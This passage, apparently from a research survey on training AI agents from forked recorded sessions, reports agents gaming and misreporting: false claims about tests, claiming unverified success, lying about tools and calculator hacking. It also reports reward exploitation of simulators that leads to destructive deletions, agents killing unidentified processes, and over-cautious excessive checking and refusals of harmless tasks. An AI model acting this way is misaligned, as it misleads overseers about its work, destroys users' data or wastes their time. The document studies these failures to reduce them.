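Wu and colleagues deal with this in SWE-Together, their benchmark of real coding sessions, by having a language model play the user. After each agent turn, the simulated user receives the original user's goals, the conditions under which that user spoke up, a summary of what the new agent just did, and its own earlier messages. It can stay silent, ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask it to check something external. Human judges were shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked to pick the real one. They picked the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgments, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

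Kim and colleagues found a serious weakness in this simulator that the human judges had not found. They compared four designs on 89 real sessions, with two replays of each, and had a language model label the errors. Two of the designs were SWE-Together and their own SWE-WhatIf. The others were SWE-Interact, which plays a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time, and a simple simulator that is given only the user's goals and criteria. The table gives the share of replays with at least one error of each kind.

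| Simulated user | Asks for something too early | Asks for extra work | Stays passive where the real user stepped in | Leaves out a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

SWE-Together simulates the user from a list of the user's recorded messages. When a new agent took a different path, usually none of the messages fit, so the simulated user accepted the work or told the agent to continue. SWE-WhatIf instead uses the user's aims, the criteria for meeting them, and the circumstances that led the user to raise or drop each aim, so the simulated user can object to an early commit only if the agent makes one.

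Kim and colleagues also replayed the sessions with one agent told to avoid actions the real user had objected to and another told to repeat them. With a good simulator, the first agent should do better. It won 66.3% of comparisons with SWE-WhatIf. With SWE-Together it won 55.6%, which could be chance.

Passivity is the most dangerous of these errors for a safety fork. If a model announces that it will delete `pg_old` and the simulated user says nothing, training may teach the model that announcing an action is enough. SWE-Together's simulated user also can't interrupt the agent during a turn, but a real user who sees the wrong directory name on the screen may be able to stop the command.

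Simulated users are also too agreeable in other settings. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike, gave more information at the start, and objected less when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on similar tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the user. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

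Simulated users can make far fewer errors when their job is narrower. Reviewers of the simulated user in *AppWorld-UL* (2026) checked whether a person with the same information would have responded similarly to the agent, and judged only 4 of 312 responses (1.3%) incorrect. Meeting that standard is easier than correctly deciding when an annoyed user would step in.

On the invented server, the hard part of simulating the user is deciding what they knew. Suppose the model asks at step 41 whether anyone still needs `pg_old`. A simulated user who had seen the message at step 45 could answer that it is the only copy. But the real user may have learned this only from the accident, and might have replied at step 41 that the directory was old and could be deleted. A simulated user with hindsight would make asking look far more reliable than it is, and the model could learn to ask instead of inspecting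 `/mnt/backup`. The simulated user should therefore know only what the real user could have known at the fork point.

Existing tests may miss such faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered simulated users to test whether four evaluation suites would detect the changes. None detected a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback, although this bias changed the agents' scores and rankings.

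### Errors over long continuations

Small error rates add up. If each response has a 98% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, a continuation of n steps has a 0.98^n chance of containing no bad response.

| Steps per continuation | One continuation has no bad response | All eight continuations have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 85% |
| 5 | 90% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 20% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.03% |

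The last column matters because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so an error in one continuation can change the advantages of all eight.

Measured error rates also rise as a simulation goes on. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) checked whether simulated responses agreed with the state of the environment. For ordinary language models, the pass rate fell from 96.1% in the first five steps to 89.4% after step 25. For the paper's proposed diffusion models, which fill in a whole passage instead of writing from left to right, it fell from 96.8% to 91.7%. At 89.4% per step, the chance of 25 acceptable responses in a row is about 6%.

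The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because many bad responses don't affect the outcome. *From Word to World* (2025) tested whether action sequences agents worked out in a simulated environment would also work in the real one. In three structured text-based environments, with tasks such as household chores, the consistency ratios were 96%, 91% and 92%. Simulations of more open-ended environments drifted further, although real observations along the way reduced the error considerably.

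The same paper found that ratios often fell below 70% when the acting agent was weaker and had habits unlike those in the simulator's training data. Forked training may run into the same problem, because it changes the model's habits on purpose. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* calls this problem "hallucination drift", in which an agent explores states unlike those the simulator was trained on and the simulator's responses become less and less like those of any real environment.

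### When training exploits the simulator

In an evaluation, a simulator's mistakes add noise or bias to the result. Training can also make the mistakes more frequent. Suppose a model runs `/opt/backup.sh --verify` on the invented server. The real script has no such option and would print an error, but the tool simulator returns "backup verified", as a command with this name normally would. The model then deletes `pg_old`. If the scoring procedure accepts the simulated result, the continuation gets a reward of 1 in very few steps. At first, perhaps one continuation in fifty includes this command. If the reward is also higher for short sessions, each update makes the command more common, until the model routinely runs this nonexistent check and then deletes the database.

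*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this possibility is nearly unavoidable. If a simulator and a real environment do not rank all policies identically, any continuous range of policies contains two that they rank in opposite order, except in trivial cases where every policy does equally well. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it doesn't establish whether a given training run will find such a pair or how much harm the reversal would do.

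*LOGIGEN* (2026) provides direct experimental evidence, though for simulated users, not tools. It trained agents against the same simulated user at two temperatures (temperature controls how varied a language model's output is). At the lower temperature, training reward rose faster and higher, but the agent's real performance deteriorated because it had learned phrasings that reliably drew hints or favourable replies. Performance held up at the higher temperature. More variation makes this kind of exploitation harder, but it wouldn't help with an error that the simulator makes consistently, such as accepting an invented option.

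Agents have nevertheless improved on benchmarks after training with simulated tools. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) shows that a language model can write realistic tool results from the interaction history, the tools' specifications and an example session. Agents trained with its method, Simia-RL, did better on a benchmark of office tasks than agents trained in the real environment, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, which suggests that simulated responses may be more consistent than noisy real ones. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also reports larger gains from simulation than from real environments alone, partly because its simulator can deliberately create difficulties, such as returning only part of a result so that the agent has to look further.

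These results show that exploitation does not always ruin training. But an average success rate would barely change if an agent learned one rare, destructive habit. Consistency may also be a disadvantage in safety training, where the model must learn to handle stale directories and half-working backup jobs.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, combined simulated and real rewards to train agents on machine-learning problems, where running each solution is expensive. A language model predicted the outcome of most attempts, and the researchers ran about 10% of the groups of attempts for real. They used the real groups to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones, and gave those groups more weight in the update. The table shows their larger agent's average leaderboard percentile on competitions it had not trained on.

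| Training rewards | Score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.6 | |
| Real execution only | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Simulation only | 16.1 | 330 |
| Mixture without corrections | 16.8 | |
| Mixture with both corrections | 21.6 | 349 |

Simulation alone did worse than real execution, and adding some real groups without corrections helped only slightly. Yang and colleagues also prove that systematic error in the simulated rewards limits final performance, however long training lasts.

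For forked sessions, a developer could use sessions with full snapshots as the real groups. But the correction can't reverse the order of two scores, because the fitted curve never decreases. If the simulator scores an unchecked deletion above a careful inspection, the inspection still won't score higher after correction. Only the real groups can favour the inspection, and only if they include similar hazards.

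### Short continuations and judging the first steps

Short continuations limit both accumulated error and opportunities for exploitation. *World Models* (2026), another survey, describes an older method that starts short simulated runs from real states. A fork already starts from a real state, so the developer only has to end it early.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how short is short enough:

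$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

H is the longest safe horizon, measured roughly in steps. The simulator's error, δ, is the largest gap between its probabilities and the real ones in any situation. The tolerance, ε, is the largest reversal the developer will accept, in units where one step can earn at most 1. If δ is 2% and ε is 1, H is about eight steps.

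However, δ measures the worst-case error, not the average. A simulator whose only error is always inventing a backup in `/mnt/backup` has δ = 1, which reduces the safe horizon to two steps. The formula assumes the worst possible task and policies, so longer continuations will often be fine in practice. But a developer who doesn't know what an important directory contained has little reason to trust a long simulation that depends on it.

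The shortest option is to judge only the model's first step, or first few steps. A judge model reads the prefix and the proposed command, and scores `rm -rf /data/pg_old` low and `ls /mnt/backup` high. Nobody has to run the command or invent its result. OpenAI's forecasts mostly use single responses, and preliminary experiments with several turns did not meaningfully improve them. However, those experiments measured how often misbehaviour occurs and didn't train a model.

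Judging the first step works well when the mistake is a single action, as at step 41, but it can't teach the model what to do with the information it finds. A model could learn to list `/mnt/backup`, be rewarded for that, and then delete `pg_old` even though the backup directory is empty. To cover this, the developer makes a second fork with the listing added to the prefix, once showing an empty directory and once showing a good backup, and judges the next step in each case. The developer invents both listings and knows which action is right for each, so the reward doesn't depend on a simulator predicting the listing correctly.

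## Training experiments that start from recorded prefixes

Training from recorded prefixes can make an agent repeat particular mistakes less often, and the improvement carries over to tasks the agent works through from the beginning. The best evidence is a single experiment that trained one small model from prefixes recorded in benchmark runs. The other experiments use prefixes from benchmarks, expert demonstrations or generated scenarios, so none of the evidence comes from real users' sessions.

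### Training on an agent's own mistakes

The experiment closest to safety forking is MiRL, in which Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to work at a command line. To find the model's mistakes, they first had it attempt each of 2,017 benchmark environments twice while a larger model checked every step. When the larger model flagged a step, it also wrote a better one so that the run could continue and expose later mistakes.

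This error profiling identified 12,746 faulty steps. Claude Opus 5 sorted them into types, eight of which each made up at least 1% of the total.

| Misbehaviour | Share of faulty steps | Share of environments |
|---|---|---|
| Makes false claims about tests | 15.4% | 46.7% |
| Repeats unnecessary checks | 11.5% | 42.2% |
| Retries without fixing the cause | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Fails to produce runnable commands | 5.1% | 19.4% |
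| Kills processes without checking their identities | 4.7% | 14.0% |
| Treats guesses as facts | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| Claims success without verification | 1.7% | 8.9% |
| Prints a binary file as text | 1.4% | 6.9% |

Together the eight types cover 52.1% of the faulty steps, and at least one of them occurred in 75.4% of the environments. The other faulty steps are many different errors that each depend on a detail of one task, such as the format of a particular log file, so learning to avoid one would hardly help on other tasks.

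The most common type covers any check that runs without testing what it is supposed to test, although its name suggests lying. In one example, the agent said it would find out what happens at a score of 1, then ran a command that tested a score of 7. Killing processes without checking their identities is the type most like step 41 on the invented server, since both involve a destructive command based on a guess.

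Tian and colleagues started training episodes from the prefixes that had passed strict command replay. These prefixes came from 189 environments, and each ended just before a mistake. The model wrote 16 continuations from each fork point, and a continuation earned a reward of 1 only if it passed the task's tests and avoided the misbehaviour. The judge model read only the first five steps of each continuation and answered only yes or no, so the agent had no text from the judge to imitate.

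### Did the mistakes become rarer?

Tian and colleagues tested the trained model on 20 new prefixes for each of four misbehaviours, sampling 16 times from each prefix. Two judges rated the results, only one of which had supplied the training reward. The average reduction in misbehaviour was between 43% and 57% across the two judges. The model is unlikely to have merely learned to score well with the judge used in training, because the other judge's ratings also showed a reduction.

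The comparison below includes TMax-4B, which other researchers trained from the same base model. They started every training attempt at step zero and rewarded the model only for passing the tests.

| Share of samples that repeat the misbehaviour | Base model | TMax-4B (outcome only) | MiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tests, training judge | 26.7% | 22.5% | 8.1% |
| False claims about tests, other judge | 29.8% | 28.4% | 11.7% |
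| Printing a binary file as text | 4.1% | 21.9% | about 5% |

Outcome-only training barely reduced false claims and made one misbehaviour about five times more frequent, but it nearly eliminated steps without a runnable command, as MiRL did. The results probably differ because an agent that runs no command makes no progress and fails the tests, while a meaningless check often does no harm. If the agent's first attempt happens to be right, the outcome reward reinforces the meaningless check too.

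TMax-4B also trained on far more environments and in larger groups, so the reward was not the only difference. Because Tian and colleagues measured misbehaviour only for these three models, their results don't show how much of the reduction came from forking and how much from the judge. They did separate the two effects on task success by adding one part of the method at a time. The scores are percentages on two benchmarks of command-line tasks.

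| Training on 189 environments | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments, start at step zero, outcome reward | 43.4 | 17.6 |
| Environments where the misbehaviours occurred | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| The same, starting just before the mistake | 45.3 | 18.0 |
| The same, with the judge added to the reward | 51.8 | 21.3 |

Choosing the environments where the model had gone wrong made training worse at first, because those tasks were harder. The share of groups in which every attempt failed rose from 27.3% to 42.9%. Starting just before the mistake more than offset this loss on both benchmarks. Adding the judge improved results further, by about as much as that change had on the first benchmark and by more on the second.

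The model trained only on episodes that started partway through a task, but the benchmarks start each task from the beginning. Its score on Terminal-Bench Lite still rose from about 33% before training to 51.8% after. In this case, what the model learned at the forks carried over to complete tasks, which theory does not guarantee.

### Groups without a signal

In the full method, 42.2% of groups gave no training signal because all 16 continuations earned zero. This happened mainly because the model often couldn't finish the task, so even its careful continuations scored zero. The misbehaviours were common enough to provide a signal. The base model repeated a false claim in about a quarter of its samples, and at that rate 99% of groups of 16 would contain both good and bad behaviour.

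Requiring the task to pass its tests, in addition to rewarding the judge's verdict, makes the signal sparser but prevents the agent from learning that inaction is safe. If the developer rewarded only the verdict, an agent at step 41 could earn full reward by doing nothing for five steps.

Tian and colleagues also tried partial credit, training a version of the model on the test result combined with a judge's rating of the whole run against a checklist for each task. Only 0.13% of this version's groups lacked a signal, and training cost $770 instead of $1,960, but the model scored 4.2 points lower on Terminal-Bench Lite.

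MiRL used 35% as many rollouts and 39% as many GPU-hours as TMax-4B. It beat TMax-4B by 4.4 points on Terminal-Bench Lite, though the researchers also used that benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two were roughly level, with averages of 21.1% and 20.2% over 16 further test runs and a standard error of about 0.6. Adding environments raised the Lite score with diminishing returns, from 42.0% with a quarter of the environments to 48.0% with half and 52.4% with twice as many.

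These results come from one model with 4 billion parameters. Tian and colleagues trained each version only once, so their error bars reflect variation between test runs, not between training runs. They also did not remeasure four of the eight misbehaviours after training, including the most destructive, killing unidentified processes. A remaining error rate of 8% is tolerable for sloppy tests but too high for safety failures such as deleting the only backup.

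### Other ways to choose the fork point

MiRL forks just before a known mistake. Other methods choose the point where the model has the most to learn. Prefix Sampling, by Zhu and colleagues, targets a particular success rate. PrefixRL, by Setlur and colleagues, controls difficulty through prefix length. *PivotRL* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, selects turns where the model's own choices earn different rewards.

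| Method | Source of the prefixes | Fork point |
|---|---|---|
| MiRL | The model's own benchmark runs, with a larger model's corrections | Just before a known type of mistake |
| Prefix Sampling | The model's own attempts during training | Where about half the continuations succeed |
| PrefixRL | Correct solutions to hard reasoning problems | Far enough into the solution for the model to succeed sometimes |
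| PivotRL | Expert demonstrations of agent tasks | Where sampled actions earn different rewards |

Prefix Sampling adjusts the difficulty of tasks to bring the pass rate close to 50%. It replays the start of a failed attempt to make an easy task harder, and the start of a successful one to make a hard task easier. If only one or two of eight ordinary attempts succeed, the next group starts partway through a successful attempt. A controller changes the length of the replayed part whenever the pass rate drifts more than three percentage points from 50%.

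The gain on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, was mainly in speed. A 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and a 32-billion-parameter model needed 173 hours instead of 268. The smaller model's own best score was 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary method.

A smaller experiment on mathematics problems is more informative for safety. Using only successful prefixes, as head starts on hard problems, made training 1.13 times as fast. Adding failed prefixes, so that the model also had to recover from its own bad starts, made training 1.92 times as fast. Apparently, a model that usually does well can learn a lot from starting in a bad position, and an agent forked at step 41 starts in one. But the method needs failed attempts to fork from, and rare mistakes produce few of them.

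Setlur and colleagues work with reasoning problems that a model almost never solves in 512 attempts. They keep sampling until they have one correct solution, then give the model the first part of it and train it to finish. Prefix length matters because accuracy often stays near zero until the prefix includes a key idea, then jumps. They train on a mix of these prefixed problems and the originals. Compared with imitating the correct solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning, the method reached the same training reward with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions, and its final reward was three times as high.

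Setlur and colleagues trained a model only on problems with prefixes and found that it also improved on the same problems without them, which they call back-generalisation. This suggests that practice at step 41 could indirectly change what an agent does at step 12, even though prefix masking keeps the earlier steps out of the update. However, the evidence comes from mathematical text, where the prefixes were correct and there were no files or processes to restore. Nobody has shown that training an agent to recover from a bad session also teaches it to avoid getting into one.

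Before training starts, *PivotRL* samples several actions at each turn of an expert's run. An action earns a reward if it does the same job as the expert's, even if the text differs. *PivotRL* keeps a turn only if some actions earn a reward, others don't, and the average reward is low. This filter matters because 71% of randomly chosen turns gave no training signal.

| Training on the same expert data | Score |
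|---|---|
| No training | 44.4 |
| Imitation | 58.4 |
| Random turns, reward for an exact match | 57.3 |
| Random turns, reward for an equivalent action | 59.7 |
| Selected turns, reward for an equivalent action | 63.8 |

PivotRL also beat imitation on terminal tasks and web browsing, but it scored 32.7% on SWE-bench Verified, below imitation's 37.4%. Its clearest advantage is that the model kept more of its ability on other tasks. Across eight benchmarks unrelated to the training, imitation lowered the average score by 9.8 points, while PivotRL left it almost unchanged. Training on terminal tasks by imitation lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition from 86.0 to 21.6, while PivotRL on the same data lowered it only to 82.9. NVIDIA has since used PivotRL in training Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters.

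Session logs don't include expert actions, and at step 41 the logged action is the one to avoid. A developer would need a judge or a rule instead of the comparison with an expert. The selection step is still useful because sampling the next action requires only the text of the prefix, so a developer could screen thousands of logged turns and rebuild the environment only for the promising ones. But screening with a few samples misses rare mistakes. It's safer to find those by searching the logs for cases where they have already happened, as MiRL does in benchmark runs.

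### Prefixes from another model

A session log comes from the deployed policy, while the model in training may be a later version or a different model. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, studied a related mismatch in distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. In their method, ReOPD, the student reads part of a recorded teacher run and writes the next action. The teacher then scores that action token by token, and the action is not executed.

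Liao and colleagues describe a "prefix trap". If the student writes its own history, the training covers situations the student will face, but the teacher may give poor advice in situations it would never have got into. If the teacher writes the history, its advice is reliable, but the student may never reach those situations. Their bound on the gap between the training objective and an ideal one has a term for each problem:

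$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \sum_t \alpha_t \left\{ 2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_t, \rho_t) + \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \rho_t}[\epsilon_t(h)] \right\}$$

d_t is the distribution of histories the student reaches by step t, and ρ_t is the distribution used in training. TV measures how much the two differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). B is the largest possible loss, ε_t is the error from using the teacher's advice instead of ideal advice, and α_t is the weight of step t. Both sides are averages over tasks.

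For forked reinforcement learning, the first term is again the coverage problem. The second term shrinks if the reward comes from running tests in an accurate environment, because test results don't depend on who wrote the history, but it grows again if the reward comes from a judge model that is less reliable on unfamiliar sessions.

ReOPD addresses the trap by sampling early steps more often, since student and teacher have had less time to diverge there. By default, it samples step t in proportion to 0.6^t. The baseline was training on histories the student generated itself. On mathematics problems with a Python tool, ReOPD raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter student over this baseline from 55.1 to 57.2 with one teacher and from 51.0 to 53.7 with another. On search tasks the two methods tied. ReOPD needed no tool calls while training the student, and each rollout was at least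 four times faster.

But these tasks allowed at most 16 tool calls. Under the same schedule, training would sample step 41 about a billionth as often as step 1. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) finds that the schedule does not transfer to tasks with tens or hundreds of turns. Its method has the teacher complete runs that the student began, and uses evidence from later in each run to choose which steps to replay. Safety forks need a similar method, because dangerous moments often come late.

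Liao and colleagues tested how much it matters which model wrote the prefix by keeping the teacher fixed and varying the source of the prefixes. The student did best with the teacher's own prefixes and worse with those from larger or stronger models. Mixing in runs from earlier, weaker versions of the teacher made almost no difference. A small change between the deployed policy and its successor may therefore be harmless, while logs from an unrelated model could make training less effective.

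Setlur and colleagues, however, found similar gains when a Llama model continued prefixes from a Qwen model. The two results are compatible because the reward in PrefixRL depends on whether the final answer is correct, so no teacher has to give advice about an unfamiliar history. For a forked session, this favours rewards based on the state of the rebuilt server over a judge's opinion of each step.

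Setlur and colleagues also tested whether the model copies the approach it finds in the prefix. In controlled experiments, it learned to abandon a poor strategy even when the prefix used it, and did so with less computation than ordinary reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for forks from careless sessions, but in the SWE-Residual experiments, agents sometimes accepted earlier work without checking it.

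There is much less evidence on whether a model detects that it did not write its history and behaves differently as a result. MiRL's prefixes mix the agent's own steps with corrections from a larger model. Tian and colleagues chose that model from the same family as the agent so that the corrections would resemble the agent's style, but they did not compare these prefixes with unmixed ones.

Some methods, such as *SAPD* (2026), don't use the environment. *SAPD* lists logged agent interactions among its possible sources and samples at least two next actions from each prefix without executing any. Like forked training with prefix masking, it applies no loss to the prefix. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) instead replays part of a strong teacher's run in the environment and trains the student on both the teacher's steps and the student's own continuation. This makes sense when the prefix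 is a good example, but if applied to the session on the invented server, it would also train the model on the steps that led to the accident.

### Safety training and over-caution

An agent can avoid every hazard by refusing to act, so a safety result means little without a measure of how much the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell. Three studies train on prefixes and measure over-caution, but none applies reinforcement learning to an agent's full continuations from dangerous moments.

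*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji et al., 2026) studies attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. One message might ask for a function that returns `rm -rf`, another for a function that returns `/`, and a third for a command that combines them. The researchers generate these conversations, cut each one just before the agent answers the last message, and discard any in which the harm has already happened. They then show the same model the whole aim in a single message, which makes the danger easier to recognise, and keep a safe refusal as the training target.

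Training keeps the model frozen and teaches a small add-on to produce the signal that leads the model to this refusal when it reads the original conversation. A second loss term penalises changes in the model's behaviour on harmless prefixes. On three models, the share of successful attacks fell from 48–66% to 0–8%.

With this method, the agent refused none of 50 harmless tasks, but by the rule of three its true refusal rate could still be around 6%. On AgentDojo, a separate benchmark of attacks hidden in tool results, success at harmless tasks rose by 5.2 points for one model and fell by 2.2 and 1.1 points for the other two. When Dai and colleagues used a smaller model for the add-on, however, one setting made the agent refuse 45% of harmless tasks. Refusal rates also don't capture milder problems, such as needless questions and repeated checks.

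In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a separate model, called a guard, to approve or block each action before the agent carries it out. They generate a run in which an agent does something unsafe at a known step. They then keep everything before that step and regenerate the rest twice, once with the agent declining the action and once with it finding a safe alternative. They also add a harmless run that uses the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself. A simulator supplies the tool results, so both the prefixes and the continuations are synthetic.

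After imitation training on this data, the guard was over-cautious, and much less accurate on safe actions than on unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues then used a version of GRPO that gives more weight to whichever kind of action the guard is currently judging less accurately. The accuracy gap was 8.0 points, compared with 13.0 under ordinary GRPO. In tests with a working agent, the guard reduced successful attacks by 77.3% and lowered the agent's task success rate by 2.8 points. The same weighting could help a forked training run that mixes hazards with harmless look-alikes, although nobody has tested it there.

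### When caution doesn't change the outcome

Excessive checking is harder to correct than refusal because the task usually succeeds anyway. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu et al., 2026) studies coding agents that rerun tests that have already passed or run a whole test suite when the task calls for one test. When instructions didn't state how much checking was needed, four leading models did more checking than the task required in 64% to 98% of runs. Their excessive runs took about 1.5 times as long as their proportionate ones.

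A "silent fork" is a turn where every action the agent might take leads to the same outcome, but some of those actions are excessive or skip a required check. The agent can't learn anything from an outcome reward there, since all the actions have the same value. This happens on the invented server if `/mnt/backup` holds a good copy, because the outcome is the same whether or not the agent checks the backup before deleting `pg_old`.

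Luo and colleagues added a penalty for excess to the reward for the whole run, but it didn't help. They rewarded a run only if it succeeded and every action in it was proportionate. Over 12 rounds of training, the rate of disproportionate runs went from 59.4% to 64.6%, a change that could be chance. In 71% of the groups with no stated amount of checking, all runs got the same reward. If an agent acts well half the time at each of five silent forks, only 3% of its runs are proportionate throughout.

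Their alternative, ForkDPO, works on single decisions. A rule-based checker finds the first excessive action in a successful run. The model then writes up to 12 new actions from the same prefix, and the checker picks a proportionate one. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one. The run is not continued after either action, so each training example needs only the text of the prefix and the two actions.

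On 48 tasks from code repositories absent from training, ForkDPO lowered the rate of disproportionate runs from 70.3% to 58.9% and the median running time from 143 to 90 seconds. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the rate is 3.6 to 19.8 percentage points. Placing the same number of pairs at random turns lowered the rate only to 67.7%. However, on tasks whose instructions stated the required checks, the share of runs that did everything asked fell slightly, from 97.1% to 93.2%.

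The risk of overcorrection was much greater when all the pairs discouraged excess. In an earlier round, Luo and colleagues compared training on only those pairs with training on a mixture that also included pairs discouraging skipped checks where the checks were required. The results below are from 24 tasks similar to those in training.

| Training pairs | Runs with excessive checking | Runs that skipped a required check | Runs that did everything asked |
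|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | | 99.0% |
| Against excess only | 6.2% | 11.5% | 69.8% |
| Against excess and against skipping | 21.9% | 0% | 99.0% |

One-sided training nearly eliminated excess actions, but it also taught the model to do less of everything. Training on the mixture avoided that side effect but lost most of the reduction in excess. Safety developers face a similar problem, because an agent may learn to hesitate everywhere if every fork penalizes acting too soon. Harmless situations that resemble the dangerous ones therefore need their own preferred actions, such as deleting an old directory once the agent has confirmed that a good backup exists.

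This kind of training could also provide the signal that the outcome reward lacks at step 41. A pair that prefers listing `/mnt/backup` to deleting `pg_old` doesn't depend on what the directory contains, and neither does a judge that scores only the first step. But somebody has to decide that the check is worthwhile. Luo and colleagues restricted their study to tasks where the instructions and the code determine how much checking is enough. They left out cases where it depends on how much harm a failure would do, which is the only reason to look in `/mnt/backup` on the invented server.

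## What real deployments show about logged states

Forking real sessions only makes sense if the situations in an old model's logs resemble those its successor will face. Benchmark experiments can't test this, but OpenAI has tested it for chat by forecasting a new model's misbehaviour from its predecessor's conversations and checking the forecasts after release. The old conversations were good substitutes for new ones, and the largest forecasting errors came mostly from flaws in the simulation. There is less evidence about agents, and their logs leave out many hazards, partly because coding tools now stop dangerous actions before there are consequences to record.

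### Forecasts checked after release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The next model wrote one response to each prefix from the older conversations. A grader model checked these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the rate of each kind as their forecast. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers revised their forecasts after the release but fixed them before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

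Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Part of the correlation comes from the large differences between categories, since a forecast that only ranked harassment above extremism would do fairly well. A forecast that each rate will stay the same as under the previous model is a harder baseline to beat. The table shows four of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

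| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.2's old rate would have been a much better guess. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts scored better than the no-change assumption in 11, but their average score was slightly worse. They were more useful where a rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, and were closer than the old rate in 8 of those 11 cases.

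OpenAI's usual safety tests, which consist of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, were worse than the forecasts at predicting the direction of change. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the tests got the direction right in 7 of 13 cases, and the forecasts in 12 of 13. A set of hazard forks resembles these tests because the developer picks moments where a model has already failed. The set may be good for training, but progress on it is a poor guide to how much behaviour has improved in ordinary use.

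### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 redo responses in its own conversations. In symbols,

$$\frac{R}{F} = \frac{R}{S} \times \frac{S}{F}$$

where R is GPT-5.4's real rate of some misbehaviour, S is its rate when it redoes responses in its own conversations, and F is the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations. R and S involve the same model and the same kind of conversation, so a gap between them points to the simulation. S and F involve the same model and simulation, so a gap between them comes from the old prefixes.

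With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so flaws in the simulation must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the real product's, which they have since fixed.

This is encouraging for forking, because S/F measures a mismatch that theory could only describe. Here, changing the model shifted the situations enough to alter average rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. But this result concerns averages for fairly common misbehaviour. A rare state missing from the old conversations would hardly affect those averages, even if it mattered most for safety.

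Newer logs are probably better. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers concluded that they should perhaps have used only the most recent conversations.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also tests forecasts based on much older conversations, using WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat prompts even elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real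 use. That behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, so logged conversations can expose faults that emerged only in later models.

The old conversations worked much less well for agent-like behaviour. In the six categories most closely tied to it, such as misrepresenting completed work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little of the long, tool-heavy work that people now give agents. Agent logs may go out of date faster than chat logs because agents' tools and tasks are changing faster.

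### From one response to a whole session

A good forecast of one response does not show that a long training episode from the same prefix would be realistic. In chat, users write the messages that set up each new situation, and they probably ask for similar things whichever model answers. An agent, however, creates most of its situations through its own earlier actions. In the invented server example, the model chose all 40 steps before step 41, and its successor might have reached a different state.

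A single response also always follows a real history. Most of a long continuation follows steps that are not in the log, and a tool simulator may have produced the results of those steps.

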